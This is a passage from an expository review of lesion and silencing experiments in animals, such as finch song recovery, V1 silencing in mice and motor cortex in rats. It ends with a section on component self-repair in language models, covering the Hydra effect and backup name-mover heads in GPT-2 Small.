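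Hong and colleagues then removed barrel cortex by suction in 11 mice, on the side of the brain opposite the whisker. One day later, these mice were impaired much as the silenced mice had been. By the second session, they performed at their earlier level. Their whisker movements and sensitivity to touch were also back to normal, so they hadn't made up for duller sensation by pressing harder against the pole. Trimming the last whisker reduced their performance to chance, which shows they were still solving the task by touch.

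Another group of eight mice rested for three days after the lesion. At their first test, they were about as impaired as the mice tested after one day, and they then recovered more gradually. Hong and colleagues conclude that returning to the task, rather than the passage of time, triggers recovery.

This excludes the purely passive recovery that the finches with Nif lesions seem to have had, but it does not show that the mice relearned the task in the ordinary sense. In the group that rested for one day, performance jumped between the first and second sessions and did not climb during the first. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a previously uninvolved circuit learning the task from scratch. The argument is good but not conclusive, since animals can also improve between practice sessions, and the slower recovery of the rested group looks more like ordinary learning. Recovery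 could also depend on experience if it came from a homeostatic process that operates only while a circuit is in use, like the one in the simulated finch neurons.

The mice did have some pathway that could support the task without barrel cortex. Hong and colleagues removed the area from another group before training, and 9 of 14 mice learned the task, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice. The mice that learned took a similar number of sessions in both groups, and those with larger lesions learned faster. Mice therefore don't need barrel cortex to learn or perform this task, whereas rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task.

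When Hong and colleagues also removed barrel cortex on the second side in six recovered mice, the mice still performed well, so the second barrel cortex was not the substitute. The striatum is a better candidate because it receives whisker signals through the thalamus that bypass barrel cortex. In eight mice whose lesions had extended into the striatum, performance never recovered. But this doesn't show that the striatum takes over from barrel cortex, because it may be just as necessary in an intact mouse. Damaging it would then prevent good performance with or without barrel cortex.

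Hong and colleagues suggest that barrel cortex and the structures below it may be redundant for this task, or that the lower structures may mainly perform the task but be disrupted by the sudden loss of cortical input. They lean towards the second explanation because the deficit was only partial and the recovery was sudden. Cells in the deep layers of cortex fire at a high rate even at rest, so losing them would deprive the structures that receive their signals of a steady input, as in the threshold circuit.

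Neither reason seems decisive. If two pathways normally both contribute to the task, losing one should also leave a partial deficit, and a switch to the other could also be sudden. Learning without barrel cortex shows that the rest of the brain can do the task, but not that it does so when barrel cortex is present. Recording from the striatum during the impaired session would help. If the disruption account is right, striatal responses to touch should be abnormal at first and then return to their original form, whereas a switch of pathways could leave the striatum with new responses.

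### Four hours without auditory cortex

O'Sullivan and colleagues found an even sharper mismatch in hearing. Their mice heard a half-second tone and licked a left port if it was low (4 kilohertz) or a right one if it was high (13 kilohertz). On a random 10% of trials, the researchers silenced auditory cortex on both sides by using light to activate inhibitory cells there. They rewarded those trials at random so that the mice could not learn a new rule for them. All nine mice became less accurate, though the loss was partial. The light had no significant effect on five mice that lacked the protein that makes these cells respond to it.

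O'Sullivan and colleagues designed the lesions to leave almost no time for recovery. They implanted wires in the auditory cortex of mice before training began. Once the mice knew the task, the researchers passed a current through the wires to destroy the tissue around them. The mice resumed the task only four hours later, and all five performed as well as before the lesion.

The mice may have been able to switch to another pathway in four hours but not in half a second. To test this, the researchers suppressed auditory cortex for four hours while the mice waited in a holding cage, then tested them for another half hour with the light still on. O'Sullivan's thesis, *The Role of Auditory Cortex in Sound Perception and Discrimination*, reports that the impairment remained. O'Sullivan and colleagues propose that injury may trigger rapid compensation that silencing alone does not.

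Nobody observed the compensation happening. The lesioned mice showed no deficit at their first test, so they may have recovered within four hours or may never have been impaired. Results from Goshen and colleagues' mice and from the monkeys with the silenced parietal area show that, at least in other circuits, silencing an area without injuring it can be enough to trigger compensation.

The difference between suppression and lesions may have more ordinary explanations. A suppressed cortex may still send out some signals, and Slonina and colleagues suggest that the areas receiving them may treat them as valid input even when they carry no information about the sound. A destroyed cortex sends no signals, and those areas might ignore missing input more easily than uninformative input. The light also flickered a hundred times a second during the four hours of suppression, so it may have imposed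 a rhythm on the cortex as well as quieting it. The affected areas may also have differed in size. The light suppressed activity over about 1.75 millimetres, enough to cover all the main fields of auditory cortex, while each lesion came from a pair of wires 0.75 millimetres apart. If the lesions removed less of auditory cortex than the light silenced, surviving cortex could account for some of the difference.

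Three explanations fit the mismatch between the effects of suppression and lesions on this task: the injured brain switches to another pathway, the suppressed cortex interferes with a pathway that would work without it, or the lesions left enough cortex to perform the task. Lesioning a mouse's cortex while it is still suppressed would distinguish some of these explanations. If leftover signals from the cortex caused the impairment, performance should improve as soon as the lesion cut them off.

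### Removing two parts at once

Researchers can test whether a parallel route sustains a function after a lesion by removing that route too. In a classic example from 1980, Schiller, True and Conway studied monkeys with lesions of two eye-movement areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Losing either area alone caused only limited deficits, but monkeys without both could hardly look at visual targets and moved their eyes over a much smaller range.

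Auditory cortex has a similar pair of areas. Slonina and colleagues describe a study in which experimenters cooled a cat's primary auditory cortex and the neighbouring dorsal zone, separately and together, while the cat located sounds. The full deficit appeared only when both areas were cold. Researchers often mistakenly attribute this deficit to primary auditory cortex alone, because lesions aimed at that area often damage the dorsal zone as well.

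A deficit that appears only after both areas are removed doesn't prove that they compute the same thing. Suppose the unit in the threshold circuit fires when its total input reaches 5, and it receives 4 from its own input and a background drive of 1 from each of two areas. The total is 6 with both areas present and 5 with one removed, so the unit fires in either case, but removing both lowers the total to 4 and the unit stops firing. This looks like the loss of two redundant routes, even though both areas supply only background drive and no information.

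Recording from the remaining area can settle this, as Li and colleagues showed in 2016. Their mice had to remember briefly whether to lick left or right. During this delay, neurons in premotor cortex fire differently depending on the direction the mouse is about to choose. Li and colleagues used light to silence premotor cortex on one side for part of the delay. When the light went off, the neurons on that side quickly returned to activity that matched the planned direction. When the researchers silenced both sides, the difference in activity between left and right licks did not return.

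General excitation from the other hemisphere could have restarted the silenced neurons, but it could not have restored the direction the mouse had planned, so the intact side must have supplied that information. Li and colleagues also cut the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres and found that each side could maintain the plan on its own. This is one of the clearest examples of a parallel route, because the hemispheres hold two copies of the same information and one can restore the other through the connection between them. The recovery happens within a single trial, far too fast for relearning. It restores a side after silencing ends, which is different from compensating for the permanent loss of that side.

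### Other cells in the same area

Some substitutes are inside the area being tested. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues (2016) in which mice learned to associate a place with cocaine. The researchers genetically marked the CA1 cells that were active in that place, about 6% of the area's main excitatory cells, and later silenced them with light. Other CA1 cells that had been quiet there immediately became active and formed an alternative map. The mice then lost their preference for the place.

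Other cells in CA1 came to represent the place, but they did not restore the memory. Their map was neutral, and Trouche and colleagues used it to replace the association with cocaine. The mice lost the behaviour that had depended on the original cells. Renewed activity in an area after silencing is therefore not enough to show that the area's function has returned.

The speed of the change suggests that the quiet cells already had the connections they needed and that activity in the marked cells had been suppressing them. This is a concern for any experiment that silences only some of an area's cells, because the remaining cells may then behave differently.

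Denny and colleagues give another example from the dentate gyrus, also part of the hippocampus. Destroying or silencing most of it tends to impair forming new memories but not recalling old ones. Yet silencing only the 6 to 9% of its cells that were active during learning does impair recall, while silencing a similar number of randomly chosen active cells does not. As with neuron 0 in the Space Invaders network, the smaller intervention causes the larger deficit.

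One possible reason is that other routes to recall take over when the whole dentate gyrus is silenced, but when most of it is still active, the rest of the brain continues to rely on its signal, which would be wrong without the missing cells. Denny and colleagues more cautiously propose asking under what conditions the dentate gyrus is necessary for memory, rather than whether it is, since the answer depends on how many cells an experimenter inhibits, for how long, and at what stage of learning or recall.

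### Songs that return to an altered circuit

Adult zebra finches can recover their song after partial damage to the brain area HVC. No other area is known to substitute for HVC, so the recovery probably relies on what is left of it. Poole, Markowitz and Gardner (2012), in *The Song Must Go On*, cut HVC in two on both sides of the brain. The birds then sang more slowly and variably, but their song recovered within days. They largely did not need to hear themselves or practice singing to recover.

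Carlos Lois's group at the California Institute of Technology tried a much larger disruption. In *Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior after large scale neuronal perturbation*, Wang, Torok, Duffy and colleagues (2024) used a genetic method to disable most of the excitatory neurons in the HVC of adult finches. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* reports that this disabled about 70% of HVC's neurons. The birds lost their normal songs but recovered them fully within two weeks.

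To test whether the birds were relearning the song, the researchers prevented some of them from singing for ten days after it had broken down. Caltech reports that these birds then sang correctly "as if nothing had happened", but the paper's summary describes only substantial improvement without singing. Even that improvement is hard to explain by practice, because a bird that neither sings nor hears a song has no errors to correct. Hong and colleagues raised the possibility that the effects of the Nif lesions might have faded only because the birds had tried to sing. In this HVC experiment, at least, much of the recovery happened without any attempts to sing.

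After the recovery, the unmanipulated neurons received more excitatory input, which is direct evidence that cells in the same area had changed. Wang and colleagues restored the sequence in a simulation with homeostatic rules that act on single cells and on the whole population. The threshold circuit also recovered through homeostasis, but its missing area had supplied only background drive. HVC neurons take part in producing the song, so here homeostasis seems to have helped the remaining neurons rebuild a computation that had lost most of its parts. Homeostatic recovery therefore does not prove that the lost cells had a permissive role.

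It is still uncertain why the birds start to sing correctly again. Lois's group hypothesizes that the sleeping brain replays the song and repairs itself in the process, and planned to test this by recording from sleeping birds.

*Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* describes a later experiment from the same laboratory, which targeted the inhibitory neurons in HVC. An injected virus made these neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin, which lets a neuron fire but stops it from passing signals to others. Within 5 to 10 days, the song no longer resembled the original. It stayed badly degraded for weeks, far longer than after the loss of excitatory neurons, and then began to recover. By about 70 days, it was again highly similar to the original.

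Unlike the birds that were kept from singing, these birds vocalised throughout, so they could have relearned the song. The researchers tested part of that explanation by destroying lMAN, an area that young finches need for learning, in three birds beforehand. The song broke down and recovered just as it did in birds with an intact lMAN. Recovery therefore doesn't depend on that learning pathway, though three birds are too few to detect a modest slowing of recovery. Practice might also aid recovery through another pathway.

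Researchers also recorded from single neurons in HVC and in RA, the area that receives HVC's commands for the song. They recorded in the dark during the birds' normal sleeping hours and compared different birds at successive stages.

| Stage after the injection | Song | HVC firing at rest | RA firing at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Starting to degrade | Above normal | Below normal |
| 20 days | Severely degraded | Below normal | Above normal |
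| About 70 days | Highly similar to the original | Below normal | Above normal |

Some other measures did return to normal. Large voltage swings in HVC, which were unusually frequent while the song was at its worst, became as rare as in untreated birds around the time the song recovered. The timing of individual spikes relative to slow waves in HVC also became precise again. But the slow waves remained abnormally strong, and average firing rates in both areas were still abnormal when the birds were singing well.

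The song returned even though HVC and RA did not return to their original resting state. The researchers conclude that HVC reaches a new state that can produce the old behaviour. The recordings support a slightly narrower claim, because the researchers measured firing rates while the birds rested, not while they sang. Their long-term electrodes lost track of single neurons within a day or two, so the recordings cannot show whether the recovered song uses HVC's original firing sequence. That sequence could have returned while the activity around it stayed different. In the birds that lost Nif, by contrast, HVC's firing pattern during song did return.

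## Whether an area computes something or only keeps others working

Finches recover their song after losing Nif, which seems to supply little more than excitation. They also recover it after losing most of the excitatory neurons in HVC, which help produce the song itself. Recovery alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether an area's role is permissive or instructive. Distinguishing the two requires sharper definitions and an experiment in which each role would lead to a different result.

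### Using an area and needing it

In genetics, "instructive" and "permissive" describe signals in a developing embryo. An instructive signal determines which type of cell develops, so a different signal would have produced a different type. A cell needs a permissive signal only to continue developing toward a fate that is already settled.

Otchy and colleagues define a brain area's permissive role by what the behaviour needs, and its instructive role by what the behaviour uses. The difference is usually harmless, but it matters when two areas hold the same information, as P and Q do in the either-or circuit. The output uses P's signal but doesn't need it as long as Q is there, so P's role depends on whether the test is use or need. In the preprint *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues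 (2025) make the problem more visible by defining an instructive area as one that provides "essential information". They then ask separately which area the brain relies on by default.

Whether a behaviour uses an area seems a better criterion than whether it needs the area, because need depends on what else the brain contains. The criterion can be made exact by supposing that an area's activity at one moment is swapped for its own normal activity from another moment, with everything else unchanged. The area is instructive if some swaps change the behaviour to match the swapped-in activity, and permissive if the behaviour requires the area's activity but no swap changes the behaviour.

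In the threshold circuit, A always outputs 3, so swapping its activity changes nothing and A is permissive. In the either-or circuit, switching P to its active state without any input produces the output, so P is instructive even though Q could replace it. A dormant backup is neither permissive nor instructive: it holds the information, but swapping its activity has no effect until the main area is gone.

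Resample ablation replaces the activity of part of a language model with that part's activity on a different input. Light and electrodes are far too coarse to replay the normal activity of a whole brain area, so neuroscientists have to test indirectly whether an area computes something or only keeps others working. The MT experiment comes fairly close to resample ablation, because silencing neurons that preferred one direction of motion pushed the monkeys' choices away from that direction.

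### The argument from recovery without practice

The usual indirect route starts from an animal that loses an area and recovers without practising. The argument that the area was permissive goes like this:

1. The animal did not practise between losing the area and performing well again.
2. Without practice, no remaining circuit can acquire the information that the behaviour needs.
3. So another circuit already held that information before the loss.
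4. If another circuit already held it, the intact animal was using that circuit for the information and not the lost area.
5. So the lost area's role was permissive.

Step 1 is hard to guarantee. A rat without a lever still uses its paws, and Lois's group suspects that a silent finch replays its song while asleep. Even so, ordinary practice is unlikely to explain Otchy and colleagues' results, given the skills they chose to test.

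The finches with a disabled HVC are a counterexample to step 2, because what remained of the circuit evidently could rebuild much of the song without any singing. This problem is less serious when an experimenter destroys a whole area, as with Nif, but connections elsewhere could still preserve a trace of the signals the area used to send.

Although learning takes time, even a very fast recovery is not enough to justify step 2, because it can follow the loss of an area whose information the animal was using. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence* (2018), Fetsch and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' bias faded because the circuits that read MT's signals adjusted how they used them, in some cases within a second.

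Step 4 is the weakest, because showing that another circuit can produce the behaviour doesn't show that it was already doing so in the intact animal. That needs separate evidence. For the lever-pressing rats, later experiments on the striatum provide some, because silencing its input from the thalamus destroyed the skill. For other behaviours, there is often no such evidence.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion applies only to the behaviour that the experimenter measured. An area that is permissive for pressing a lever on time can still be instructive for a behaviour that the experimenter didn't test.

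Conversely, a lasting deficit does not show that an area has an instructive role, because removing the area can also damage others. Quintana and colleagues removed the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side of the brain in seven mice and later found far fewer neurons in the visual thalamus on that side. If those mice's vision never fully recovered, the cause could be the missing cortex or the damaged thalamus.

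### Three stages in mouse visual cortex

Quintana and colleagues wanted to allow time for recovery, as a lesion does, but without causing permanent damage. They trained thirsty, head-fixed mice to lick for water when a patch of moving stripes of varying contrast appeared on a screen. For each mouse, the researchers estimated a detection threshold, the contrast at which the rate of correct licks was halfway between the false-alarm rate and the mouse's best rate.

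A day after lesions to the primary visual cortex (V1), the mice needed much higher contrast to see stripes. They improved over the following week but were still worse at days 7 to 10 than before the lesions. Lesions in the part of cortex that handles touch had a far smaller effect, so the surgery itself was not the main cause of the impairment. Briefly silencing V1 in ten other mice, by using light to activate inhibitory neurons, also made them much worse at seeing faint stripes.

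For the main experiment, another 13 mice carried a protein that silences excitatory neurons directly under blue light. They went through three stages:

| Stage | When the light was on | Sessions | Detection under the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | About a third of trials, for a few seconds each | 6 | Much worse than on trials without light |
| Sustained | From before the session began until it ended | 6, on consecutive days | Recovered |
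| Intermittent again | About a third of trials | 6, of which 4 entered the analysis | Much worse again |

Between stages, the researchers ran a transition day, with one kind of silencing in the first half of the session and the other in the second. These days give some idea of how fast the changes happened. When the light first stayed on for half a session, the mice did not perform significantly better than on brief light trials, and they remained significantly worse than on trials without light. On the second transition day, the mice coped with sustained light in the first half of the session, but after the switch to intermittent silencing they were already worse on trials with light than on trials without it.

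How quickly the mice recovered in the sustained stage is unclear because the preprint is inconsistent. According to the main text, performance by the first full day differed significantly from earlier performance under brief light but not from performance without light. In the legend of the matching figure, these two results are reversed, which would mean that the mice had not yet clearly recovered. The evidence for recovery is stronger by the sixth day, when the mice did better under sustained light than under brief light in the next full intermittent session.

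The third stage matters because the possible explanations of the recovery make different predictions about it.

| Explanation | What happens during sustained silencing | Prediction when silencing becomes intermittent again |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis (V1 permissive) | An area that V1 normally excites returns to its usual activity level without V1 | The mice cope, because that area no longer depends on V1 |
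| Permanent relearning | Other circuits learn the task | The mice cope, because they have a lasting way to do the task without V1 |
| V1 as the default source of information | Decision circuits start using another source that they normally ignore | The mice fail again, because the decision circuits have gone back to relying on V1 |

By the last session Quintana and colleagues analysed, silencing V1 impaired the mice about as much as it had before the sustained stage, so they chose the default explanation.

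They also considered that homeostasis could fit the third stage if the other area adjusted to the loss of V1 but lost the adjustment once V1 was active again. V1 was active every night between the sustained sessions, so on this account the mice should have started each session badly and improved during it. But their rate of correct licks in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous session (P = 0.82).

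The first transition day strengthens this argument. The mice had not clearly recovered after half a session of sustained light, and sessions averaged 57 minutes. If they had lost the adjustment every night and recovered at the same speed each day, the dip would have lasted well beyond the first ten minutes or so.

### Residual activity and the hours between sessions

The light did not silence V1 completely. Quintana and colleagues recorded from three mice that were free to run on a treadmill and were not doing the task. Brief light cut V1's average response to high-contrast stripes by 83%, and 40 minutes of sustained light cut it by 76%, each with a standard error of 4 percentage points. About a quarter of the response remained under sustained light, so mice doing the task could have learned to use V1's remaining signal.

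The mice would also fail, recover and fail again if they changed how strong a signal they needed before responding. In a session with sustained light, every signal from V1 is weak, so a mouse has to act on weak signals to earn water. In an intermittent session, two thirds of the trials produce strong signals. A mouse that waits for strong signals will do well on those trials and miss the stripes when the light comes on. On this account, V1 would still be instructive, and no other region would have taken over from it. The lesioned mice regained much of their vision without V1 on that side, which shows that another route exists but not that the silenced mice used it.

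The same reasoning also works if V1 is permissive, which is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the superior colliculus detects the stripes, and V1 only boosts its response. Under sustained light, all of the colliculus's responses would be weak, and the mouse could learn to lick at weak ones. Once V1 was boosting most of the responses again, the mouse could return to its old criterion and miss the weak ones. A learned criterion could last overnight, so there would be no dip at the start of each session. The measure of detection takes false alarms into account, but it can't rule this out. Recordings from the colliculus during all three stages would show whether its responses to the stripes stayed weak while the mice recovered.

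The researchers also silenced only the left V1, while the mice watched the screen with the right eye. This is a sensible design because most nerve fibres from a mouse's right eye cross to the left side of the brain, but the right V1 kept working. It may be part of the alternative source, which Quintana and colleagues did not identify.

V1's activity between sessions is also a problem for the default explanation. If decision circuits go back to relying on V1 whenever it is available, they should have done so every night, and the mice should again have performed badly at the start of each day. The explanation can still hold if the circuits switch only during the task. A mouse in its home cage gets no water for licking at stripes, so nothing there would teach it to rely on V1 for the task again. This would fit the result from another experiment, in which researchers suppressed the auditory cortex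 of mice for four hours in a holding cage and the mice still failed when they returned to the task.

A defender of homeostasis can likewise propose that neurons adjust only while they are being used for the task. The adjustment would have to persist through a night of normal V1 activity, yet largely disappear within half a session of intermittent silencing. That is conceivable, but learning is a more natural fit. The experiment is strong evidence against permanent relearning and against a lasting homeostatic change. V1 is therefore likely the default source of information for this task, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mice recovered by switching to another source or by reading a weakened signal differently.

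### Dispensable for which task?

An area that is permissive or unnecessary in one task can be instructive in another. Mizes and colleagues tested this for motor cortex by training rats to press three levers in a set order. Six rats practised the same order until it was automatic. Their success rate dipped after lesions of motor cortex on both sides, but five recovered within the first few days. The sixth had learned to reach the levers in an unusually contorted posture.

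Lights showed seven other rats which lever to press next for three trials. The rats then had to repeat the same order from memory for three more trials before it changed. After the lesions, their success fell to around 8%, the level expected from guessing, and a month of further training did not restore it. They could still press a lever without difficulty. Most of their errors came from turning to the wrong lever and pressing it, as expected if they had lost the information about where to go next.

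In separate sessions, the same seven rats had also practised one fixed order until they performed it as fast and accurately as rats trained on nothing else. Surprisingly, losing motor cortex severely impaired this automatic sequence too, and extended training did not restore it. Two rats could therefore perform the same movements in the same order equally well, yet only one would depend on motor cortex, because of what else it had learned.

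Mizes and colleagues use a simulated network to suggest an explanation. Circuits below the cortex can learn a fixed sequence by linking each movement to the next, because a press on lever A always leads to lever B. If A sometimes leads to C, the previous movements no longer determine the next one, and the network needs the cue, which only its motor cortex module receives. In the simulation, practising the flexible task kept the fixed sequence dependent on that module, just as it kept the sequence dependent on motor cortex in the rats. The researchers chose to send the cue only to that module, so the simulation shows that the explanation could work, but it doesn't show that rats' brains are wired this way.

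In mice, the role of motor cortex can change within about a second during a bout of licking. In the preprint *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement*, Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick a spout that gave water at the first touch. Silencing motor cortex at the start of a bout disrupted the licking. Silencing it from the fourth touch onwards had no detectable effect, even though some of its activity still tracked the tongue.

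The researchers then retrained the four mice from the silencing experiment so that a second drop of water arrived at the sixth touch on half of the trials. Silencing at the fourth touch now reduced the rate of licking and left the mice unable to aim their tongues to the side. This happened even on trials without a second drop, which differed from the original trials only in that more water was possible. Dragoi and colleagues conclude that motor cortex stays involved while a mouse is uncertain about what it will feel and do next.

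This result is hard to explain if every effect of silencing comes from the sudden loss of input, because silencing the same area in the same mice, with the same method and at the same point in a bout, had no effect in the simpler task. But the result doesn't show that motor cortex was instructive in the harder task, because brainstem circuits might depend on background excitation from motor cortex only when the mouse is waiting for another drop.

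A standard test can also miss an area's contribution by averaging over many trials. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) built an obstacle course that rats crossed in the dark to reach water. They could make any step give way under a rat's weight without warning. They lesioned the forelimb area of motor cortex in 11 rats, gave them four weeks to recover, and compared them with 11 controls.

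The groups looked alike on almost every measure. By the fourth day of training on stable steps, the lesioned rats took 4.4 seconds to cross and the controls took 4.6. Both groups learned to cross when every step was unstable. When the steps varied from trial to trial, both adjusted their posture according to what had happened on the last two crossings. An experimenter with only these data would have concluded that rats don't need forelimb motor cortex to cross difficult ground.

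But the groups differed the first time a step collapsed. Eight of the 11 lesioned rats mainly stopped, some for several seconds, compared with one of the 11 controls (P = 0.009). The other controls investigated the step or quickly adjusted their movement and carried on. Two rats with much larger lesions walked over the collapsing steps for several trials without appearing to notice any change.

This evidence is limited because each animal can experience its first collapse only once. The lesions also varied greatly in size. Lopes and colleagues report that the rats with the largest lesions halted while those with the smallest reacted like controls, which links the effect to the amount of tissue lost. In three intact rats, electrodes over motor cortex recorded a large response that peaked about 70 milliseconds after a rat stepped on an unexpectedly loose step, before any visible reaction. Motor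 cortex is therefore active early enough to contribute to the reaction, but the recording doesn't show what it contributes.

### Choosing methods whose weaknesses differ

Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, argue that such experiments are hard to interpret because functions are spread over large networks. They review the assumptions behind manipulating circuits in behaving animals and the strengths and limitations of different approaches. The practical lesson is to combine methods with different biases, since testing more animals with the same method does not remove its bias.

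Lopes and colleagues chose permanent lesions because they expected the rest of the brain to have stabilised by the time of the test. But lesions also leave time for compensation, while brief silencing leaves little time for the brain to stabilise. If both methods impair a behaviour, neither problem can easily explain the result alone. If only brief silencing does, the area may be permissive, meaning it only keeps other areas working, or it may be the default source of information that another source can replace. More silencing or lesion experiments won't show which.

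Long but reversible silencing can help show whether an area computes something or only keeps others working. Quintana and colleagues point out that any laboratory already using light to silence an area could add it without much extra equipment. It also requires recordings from the silenced area, to check how much activity survives, and from the areas that receive its signals.

The licking mice would be a good next case. If motor cortex stayed silent throughout several sessions with two possible drops, the mice might recover their aim. If brief silencing then disrupted it again, a lasting homeostatic repair would be an unlikely explanation of the recovery. Brainstem recordings could show whether neurons there still distinguished left from right while the mice were failing. If they did, that would suggest the neurons had lost excitation but not the information about where to lick.

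## How language models offset the loss of a component

Researchers need recordings from the brainstem to know what its neurons do just after motor cortex goes silent. In a language model, they can measure the equivalent directly by running the same text with and without a component and comparing the output of every later component. They then calculate how much of the loss the later components made up for.

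### Direct effect and total effect

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of a chosen token, usually the correct next one, leaving out whatever later components do with that output. Researchers can calculate it without ablating anything, because the logits come from the sum of all the components' outputs and each component therefore contributes a definite amount to any given logit.

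The total effect is the whole change in that logit when a researcher ablates the component. It includes the lost direct effect and the effects of every resulting change further along in the model.

If nothing later in the model responded, the logit would change by exactly as much as the ablated component's direct effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablate attention heads and define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

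self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the correct token's logit after the ablation minus its logit before, and ΔDE is the same difference for the ablated head's direct effect. (They first subtract the average of all the logits, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit. Ablating it brings its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −1.0. If the logit falls by only 0.3, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7, which means that changes elsewhere made up for 0.7 of the lost 1.0. The same head could also give other results:

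| Response to the ablation | ΔDE | Δlogit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Later changes make up for part of the loss | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Later changes overcorrect | −1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| Later components get worse | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. However, the formula gives only a net figure. If one later head makes up for 0.5 while another loses 0.5 because it relied on the missing output, the formula gives zero self-repair. The formula also covers only the removed head's direct effect, so it is unclear how far Rushing and Nanda's findings apply to heads that matter because later heads use their output.

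### Names in GPT-2 Small

Researchers found self-repair by accident, before anyone had a formula for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

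They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer the last group, the name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

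To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues took each head in turn and replaced its output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach the logits directly or through MLP layers, but not through other heads, so their measure is slightly broader than the direct effect defined above. Replacing the output of any of the three name movers sharply reduced the correct name's lead. Replacing the output of head 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, because these heads, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

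They then removed all three name mover heads at once by replacing each head's output with its average on sentences with unrelated names. The lead fell by only 5%, when it should have collapsed.

When Wang and colleagues repeated their search with the name movers removed, several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. The negative name movers opposed the correct name less, and one of them, head 10.7, had begun to support it. They selected eight of the newly important heads and called them backup name movers.

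Wang and colleagues found that the eight heads vary more than their shared name suggests. In the intact model, only four behave much like name movers. Two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and makes the model less likely to predict that name. The cut-off for including a head in the group was also arbitrary.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a somewhat larger loss from removing the three name movers. The lead fell by 0.28 from an initial 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. As in the either-or circuit, testing each part separately underestimates their combined contribution.

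Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model's activity. Training a model this way might keep it from depending on any one part.

### Layers in Chinchilla 7B

A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model that Google DeepMind had trained without any dropout. Their model was a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball), and followed these steps:

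1. Run the model on a prompt and record the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top-ranked next token.
2. Ablate one whole layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and repeat this with 15 replacement prompts.
3. Record the direct effects of all layers again.
4. Add up the changes in the layers after the ablated one.

McGrath and colleagues call this sum the compensatory effect. It is close to what Rushing and Nanda later defined as self-repair, but it applies to whole layers instead of single heads.

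McGrath and colleagues expected that ablating a layer would do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect, since it might also break later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

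In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the top-ranked token, partly cancelling what the attention layers have added. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the token, these MLP layers lowered its logit less.

The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Compensation was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth. It was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. But almost all the compensation at layer 23 came from MLP layers that erased less, and hardly any from another attention layer that contributed more, so the image of a Hydra growing new heads fits poorly there.

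McGrath and colleagues use an equation to show why total effect can't distinguish erasure from replacement. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is a component that normally equals some input u, and f is what the rest of the model adds. With complete erasure, f = −x, so y is zero whether or not x is removed. With complete replacement, f is zero while x is intact and equals u once x is removed, so y is always u. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though x, when intact, is cancelled out in the first and provides the entire output in the second.

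The result shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the idea that dropout causes self-repair, but dropout could still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 Small. Testing that would require training two copies of one model, one with dropout and one without.

It is still unclear why models develop self-repair, since they never lose a component in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause in the training text. Separate parts of a passage often give evidence about the same underlying feature, such as its topic, so a model may learn several components that each pick up some of that evidence. They report that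 the Hydra effect emerged in a model trained on artificial text with this layered structure, but not in one trained on simple statistics of word sequences.

This is a plausible account of why models have overlapping components. However, one of their theorems implies that ablating such a component would not, on average, lower the correct token's logit. In Chinchilla, the logit fell about 30% as much as it would have without compensation, so the theorem's assumptions can hold only approximately in that model.

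### Single heads on ordinary text

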